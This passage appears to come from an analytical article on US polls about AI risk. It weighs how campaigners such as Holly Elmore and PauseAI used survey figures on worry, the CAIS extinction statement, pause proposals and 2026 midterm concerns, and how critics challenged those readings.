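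Worry has risen since then. Rethink Priorities repeated the question between February and April 2025 in Pulse, its large tracking survey of US adults. Elsey and Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, report that 19% worried not at all and 37% only a little, a combined 56%, down from 72% two years earlier. The share who worried a lot or nearly all the time rose from about 8% to about 15%.

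The probability of superiority for early 2025 was 59% against April 2023 and 57% against June 2023. This is the share of random pairs, with one person from each survey, in which the person from 2025 was more worried, plus half of the ties. Judging by the rounded percentages, the person from 2025 would be more worried than the person from April 2023 in about 44% of pairs, less worried in 27% and equally worried in the rest. Elsey and Moss mistakenly interpret the measure as the share of adults who would report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023.

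Most of the increase had happened by the first wave of Pulse, which ran from July to September 2024. The measure was only 51% between that wave and the second. Rethink Priorities planned to use a third wave later in 2025 to check whether worry was levelling off.

### Why some people disagreed with the CAIS statement

Lance Bush and David Moss sorted the 342 explanations in the August study by theme, counting only what people stated explicitly, so "AI is nothing to worry about" didn't count as a denial that AI could cause extinction. One answer could fall under several themes. The percentages in the table come from Rethink Priorities.

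| Theme | Share | Typical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI will not wipe out humanity |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI is not a threat at present |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI and can control it |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do good, or fear of it is excessive |
| Not capable | 5.0% | AI has no mind, emotions or independence |
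| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

The statement's wording probably made the first theme more common. It puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". These people may still think AI is dangerous enough to need regulation. Some who denied that AI would cause extinction were worried about other harms, such as governments using it against their own citizens. Others brought up causes that the statement doesn't mention, especially climate change.

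Respondents often cited "other priorities" and "not yet" together. Moss was struck by how many people saw no need to worry about extinction now simply because AI can't cause it today. That conclusion needs a further assumption, such as that there will be time to act once the danger is closer, but few people stated one.

Among people below the median age, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of those above it. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0027), but Moss found it while looking through many possible differences between groups and said it should be confirmed in a larger study. Younger adults were more inclined than older ones to think extinction from AI possible, yet those under 25 disagreed most with the CAIS statement. The difference in priorities might help explain this, if many of those under 25 put climate change first.

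The August percentages are a poor guide to how many people hold each objection. The sample was small, young and unweighted, and the answers were short, so someone who wrote one sentence about climate change may also have thought that AI risk was science fiction. Public First let people who put the risk below 1 in 100 choose several reasons from a list. In that group, 39% said the idea sounded like science fiction, 34% didn't believe AI could defeat human civilization and 28% didn't believe it would want to. This group differed from the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement, and a list can suggest reasons people wouldn't have thought of. Still, 39% is so far above the August study's 2.9% that the study probably undercounted the science fiction objection. The most common reason in both polls was that something else was more likely to destroy civilization, which 53% of Public First's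 group chose.

Moss also warned that people may not know why they hold a view and may make up a reason when asked. Even a sincere reason may not be the deciding one, so someone who stopped believing it might still disagree with the statement.

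## How advocates used the results and what critics answered

### Elmore's case for an indefinite pause

In September 2023, Holly Elmore, who had worked at Rethink Priorities, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum for protests and other public campaigning on AI. She called the public "shockingly supportive" of pausing AI development. She cited YouGov's range of 58 to 61% support, added that Rethink Priorities had "replicated the poll and got 51%", and noted that YouGov still found 58% support in late August.

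The figures are close to the published ones, but the descriptions are less accurate. Elmore dated the 58 to 61% to the week after the pause letter, but it came from YouGov's poll of 7 to 11 April. YouGov's earlier poll, on 3 April, had found 69%, which would have supported her argument more strongly. "Replicated" is also too strong, because Rethink Priorities had deliberately changed the wording.

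A bigger problem is that Elmore was defending a stronger policy than the one respondents had considered. She wanted a "global, indefinite moratorium on the development of frontier models" (the most advanced AI systems) until it was safe to continue. Respondents had considered a pause on some AI research, prompted by a letter proposing six months. Someone can favor a short pause that gives regulators time to catch up and still oppose one with no end date.

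The poll also covered only the US. A reader of Elmore's post pointed out that Ipsos had found Americans to be among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI products, which makes US polls a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Elmore replied that she was focused on US advocacy, and that Ipsos had asked about today's products rather than future dangers. Her point about the Ipsos question is fair, but a global moratorium would still need the cooperation of countries where people are keener on AI.

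The campaign group PauseAI lists several polls on its website that come closer to what Elmore was asking for. In one, by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans wanted superhuman AI never to be built, or not to be built until developers can show that it is safe and controllable. In another, by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 69.1% supported a six-month pause on some AI development, and only slightly fewer, 62.9%, supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. By contrast, Public First had found just 24% in favor of banning new AI research. People seem much more willing to ban a hypothetical superhuman machine than AI research in general, and Elmore's moratorium on frontier models falls somewhere between the two.

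Elmore also left out the parts of the April poll that fitted her case less well. She cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 76% worried about extinction from machine intelligence, but not Rethink Priorities' finding that 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life. Both results can be true, since people may express concern about extinction when a pollster raises it but rarely think about it otherwise. But her argument relied on the public to pressure politicians through letters, calls, protests and votes, and people who seldom think about AI are unlikely to do much of that.

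### PauseAI's list and the press release

PauseAI has used the results more sparingly. An earlier version of its list, *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, gave Rethink Priorities' pause result as 50% in support and 25% opposed, one point below the published estimate of support. The current list omits that result. It still includes the Sentience Institute's finding of 69.1% support for a six-month pause and the Existential Risk Observatory's finding that US support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56% to 66%. PauseAI may have removed the result just to tidy the list, but its readers now see the higher figures for a pause and not the lower one.

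The remaining entry, on the CAIS statement, is fairer because PauseAI gives the shares who disagreed with the statement, opposed it or were neutral, as well as the 59% who agreed with it and the 58% who supported it. PauseAI labels the respondents "US citizens", although Rethink Priorities polled adults living in the United States, regardless of citizenship. In its entries on the Rethink Priorities polls, PauseAI also leaves out the low levels of daily worry about AI and the 4% who thought AI the most likely cause of human extinction.

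Rethink Priorities itself led with other findings. Its press release of 28 September 2023 was headlined "New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation", followed by a clause about their "believing that AI risk mitigation is a global priority". Both halves refer to majorities, of 70% and 59%, so "most Americans" is a reasonable summary. The word "believing" also suggests that people supported regulation because they saw AI risk as a global priority. The published results can't show that, because they come from separate polls, an April one on regulation and a June one on the CAIS statement.

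The release left the pause result out of its headline but listed it first among the findings in the body. It also reported low daily worry and other results awkward for advocates, so there is little support here for AI Impacts' warning about a possible agenda. Elmore herself made the leap from a temporary pause to an indefinite one.

### The factory-farming objection

One reader of Elmore's post argued that the public already supported going slowly, so campaigners could go straight to policymakers. Tyler Johnston disagreed. He had recently left The Humane League, an animal welfare group, where he had worked on campaigns to make companies change their practices. He has written about the tactics of such campaigns in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*.

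Johnston objected that "public support" for a policy can mean only that people favor it when a pollster asks. A pause had that kind of support, but polls had also found that almost half of US adults supported a ban on factory farming, while most Americans go on buying its products. He distinguished vaguely agreeing with an idea from "actually supporting specific, meaningful policies in a proactive way". He thought the second kind of support was the one that counted and was still missing for AI, and he proposed judging it by how AI ranks when people say what will decide their vote.

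A researcher at Rethink Priorities replied that this was broadly right but that the gap was probably smaller for AI. Most respondents eat meat, eggs or dairy, so they would see a ban on factory farming as against their own interest, whereas a pause on AI would take little from them. The researcher also expected social pressure to distort answers about AI less. Most people think factory farming is bad and know that others do too, so defending it to a pollster feels awkward. The researcher wrote that Rethink Priorities had looked briefly for the same bias in answers about AI and found no evidence of it in either direction.

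The researcher added that better polling can reduce the problem. The farming figure came from the Sentience Institute, and when Rethink Priorities ran its own versions of the survey, support for a ban fell to close to 15%. On this view, some questions produce misleadingly high support even when a well-known survey company asks them, but that doesn't mean high support in polls is always meaningless.

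The claim that there was "no evidence" of social pressure affecting the answers is fair only in the sense that the April poll's check, which asked people to guess how others saw the risk, was inconclusive. The check was also about extinction within 10 years rather than a pause, so it can't rule out that people said they supported a pause because caution seemed the responsible answer.

The point about self-interest is stronger, although it may weaken over time. Far more people use AI now than in 2023, and they might see a pause as a threat to something they like. Elmore foresaw this and gave it as a reason to campaign early. Another reader of her post suggested stressing that a pause would not affect existing products, so that people would not feel they were giving something up, as they do when campaigners ask them to stop eating meat.

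The 15% figure supports both sides, because it shows that pollsters can correct an inflated result and also how inflated a published result can be. Nobody seems to have tested support for a pause in the same way. Elsey and Moss added an opposing view to the question, which goes partway, but they didn't mention any drawback to respondents, such as later access to new medical tools. Two of the high figures on PauseAI's current list, for a six-month pause and a ban on smarter-than-human AI, also come from the Sentience Institute's polls and are worth checking with different questions.

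Another forum user gave US polls in general little weight because wording can sway the answers and respondents give up almost nothing by agreeing. This person also doubted that the public understood the technical problem of making AI safe. A politician who backed a pause, however, would anger the technology industry and appear to attack innovation. A poll can reduce this difference by stating a policy's drawbacks. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), Quinnipiac University did so in September 2026 and found that 86% of 1,202 adults supported independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed development. Support evidently remains high when a poll mentions that drawback, though many people would welcome slower development.

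Johnston also doubted whether public pressure could work on AI companies. In his experience, a company gives in when it expects a campaign to cost it more than the change the campaign demands. Switching to cage-free eggs has a limited cost, so a moderately sized campaign can cost a company more than the switch would. Falling behind in AI might cost a company far more, and he cited Google's alarm when Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. If he is right, a poll majority is less useful to campaigners against AI companies than to campaigners against food companies, and the AI campaigners would need to direct more of their effort at governments.

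### How much AI matters to voters

The result of Johnston's test was clear in 2023, when AI Impacts reviewed US polls and found that fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue.

AI played a larger part in the midterm elections of November 2026. EconoTimes reports that in a poll of 1,119 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, conducted from 8 to 12 October, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote. The economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the Iran war (64%) were well ahead. The rise from 1% to 35% is not a real trend, because people could name several issues in the 2026 poll and only one in the earlier polls, but 35% is still too many for AI to be a fringe concern.

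The same two organizations found in October that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. That is nearly twice the share who called AI one of their most important issues, the kind of gap Johnston meant.

Gallup also found that AI ranked below voters' top concerns. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities. In that October survey of registered voters, 30% rated the construction of data centers, which house the computers AI runs on, as extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

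Exit polls suggest that data centers mattered more than that. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed a data center in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

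None of this shows how many people would base their vote on a pause. Someone may object to a data center because of electricity bills, noise or the loss of farmland and have no view on superhuman AI. Blocking one may also not slow AI if the company builds elsewhere. The 2026 results show that AI can become an election issue, which was in doubt in 2023, but not that voters have taken up Elmore's demand.

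### Pause or regulation?

In October 2023, Stephen Clare argued on the forum that campaigning for a pause was bad politics. The most effective group opposing housebuilding in England, he wrote, calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England and doesn't demand an end to housebuilding. It helped shape a planning system that grants permission sparingly and often with onerous conditions. Clare suggested that people worried about AI copy this approach by asking for independent safety audits, public reports on risks and compensation for workers who lose their livelihoods to automation. Companies would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. He thought politicians would accept this more readily than a pause, and that it was closer to what most people in AI safety wanted, which was safe progress rather than no progress.

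Citing its April poll, in which 70% favored regulation and 51% favored a pause, Rethink Priorities agreed in a comment that regulation might be easier to advocate for, but said "the difference is perhaps not so big as one might imagine". It added that much would depend on the details of each policy and how campaigners presented them.

The two results can't settle the dispute, because only the pause question included an opposing view and a neutral option. Among people who took a side, the gap shrinks from 19 points to about 10, and the lack of an opposing view in the other question might explain some of the remaining gap.

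The order reverses in other polls, with 55% supporting an FDA-like agency in Monmouth's and 69% supporting a six-month pause in YouGov's. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to be asked about one policy or the other, with the same answer options and an equally strong argument against each.

It is also unclear how much a pause differs from regulation. One commenter under Elmore's post argued that any real pause would let developers proceed once they proved their systems safe, making it much like a licensing system that forbids new models by default. Elmore liked regulation partly because it is slow. She noted that US government agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment, and thought that adding a few years to AI development would be a godsend. Respondents who supported an agency like the FDA probably did not have such drastic restrictions in mind.

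Several people defended the more radical message for other reasons. One reader of Clare's post noted that past campaigns against nuclear power and geoengineering had opposed the technology outright. Another argued that Extinction Rebellion's demand for net-zero emissions in the UK by 2025 had helped make the more moderate 2050 target mainstream. The Rethink Priorities polls provide no evidence for or against this argument. To test it, a pollster would have to show some people the radical demand first and see whether they then became more favorable to the moderate one.

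### Extinction or everyday harms?

Campaigners also disagree about which danger to emphasize. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper on risk communication, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that psychological barriers make it hard for many people to act on the threat of extinction. A forum post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, takes up their argument and compares two campaigns. About 300 people came to what it calls the world's largest AI safety protest. Over the same period, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a proposed data center.

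This comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest can take a day. The townspeople also had a single local project to stop, while the protesters wanted to change an industry. But the result fits the August study, in which people who disagreed with the CAIS statement most often said other problems deserved priority. Such people may be easier to reach through a problem they already care about.

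The same post cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries as a sign that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. By contrast, Rethink Priorities found that Americans' general worry about AI rose between 2023 and 2025. Both findings could be true if people now worry more about jobs, scams or their children but less about losing control of AI. Differences in the countries surveyed or the wording of the questions could also explain the discrepancy.

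*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues for starting with ordinary concerns such as job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The article suggests that these ordinary concerns could lead legislators to consider extinction risk, though people in AI safety have often feared that they would crowd it out of legislation.

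The April poll gives this approach some support, because worry about AI was tied more closely to expecting harm in general than to expecting extinction. But people who join a campaign over jobs or surveillance may be satisfied with retraining programs or a privacy law, and neither would stop a company from building a more powerful model.
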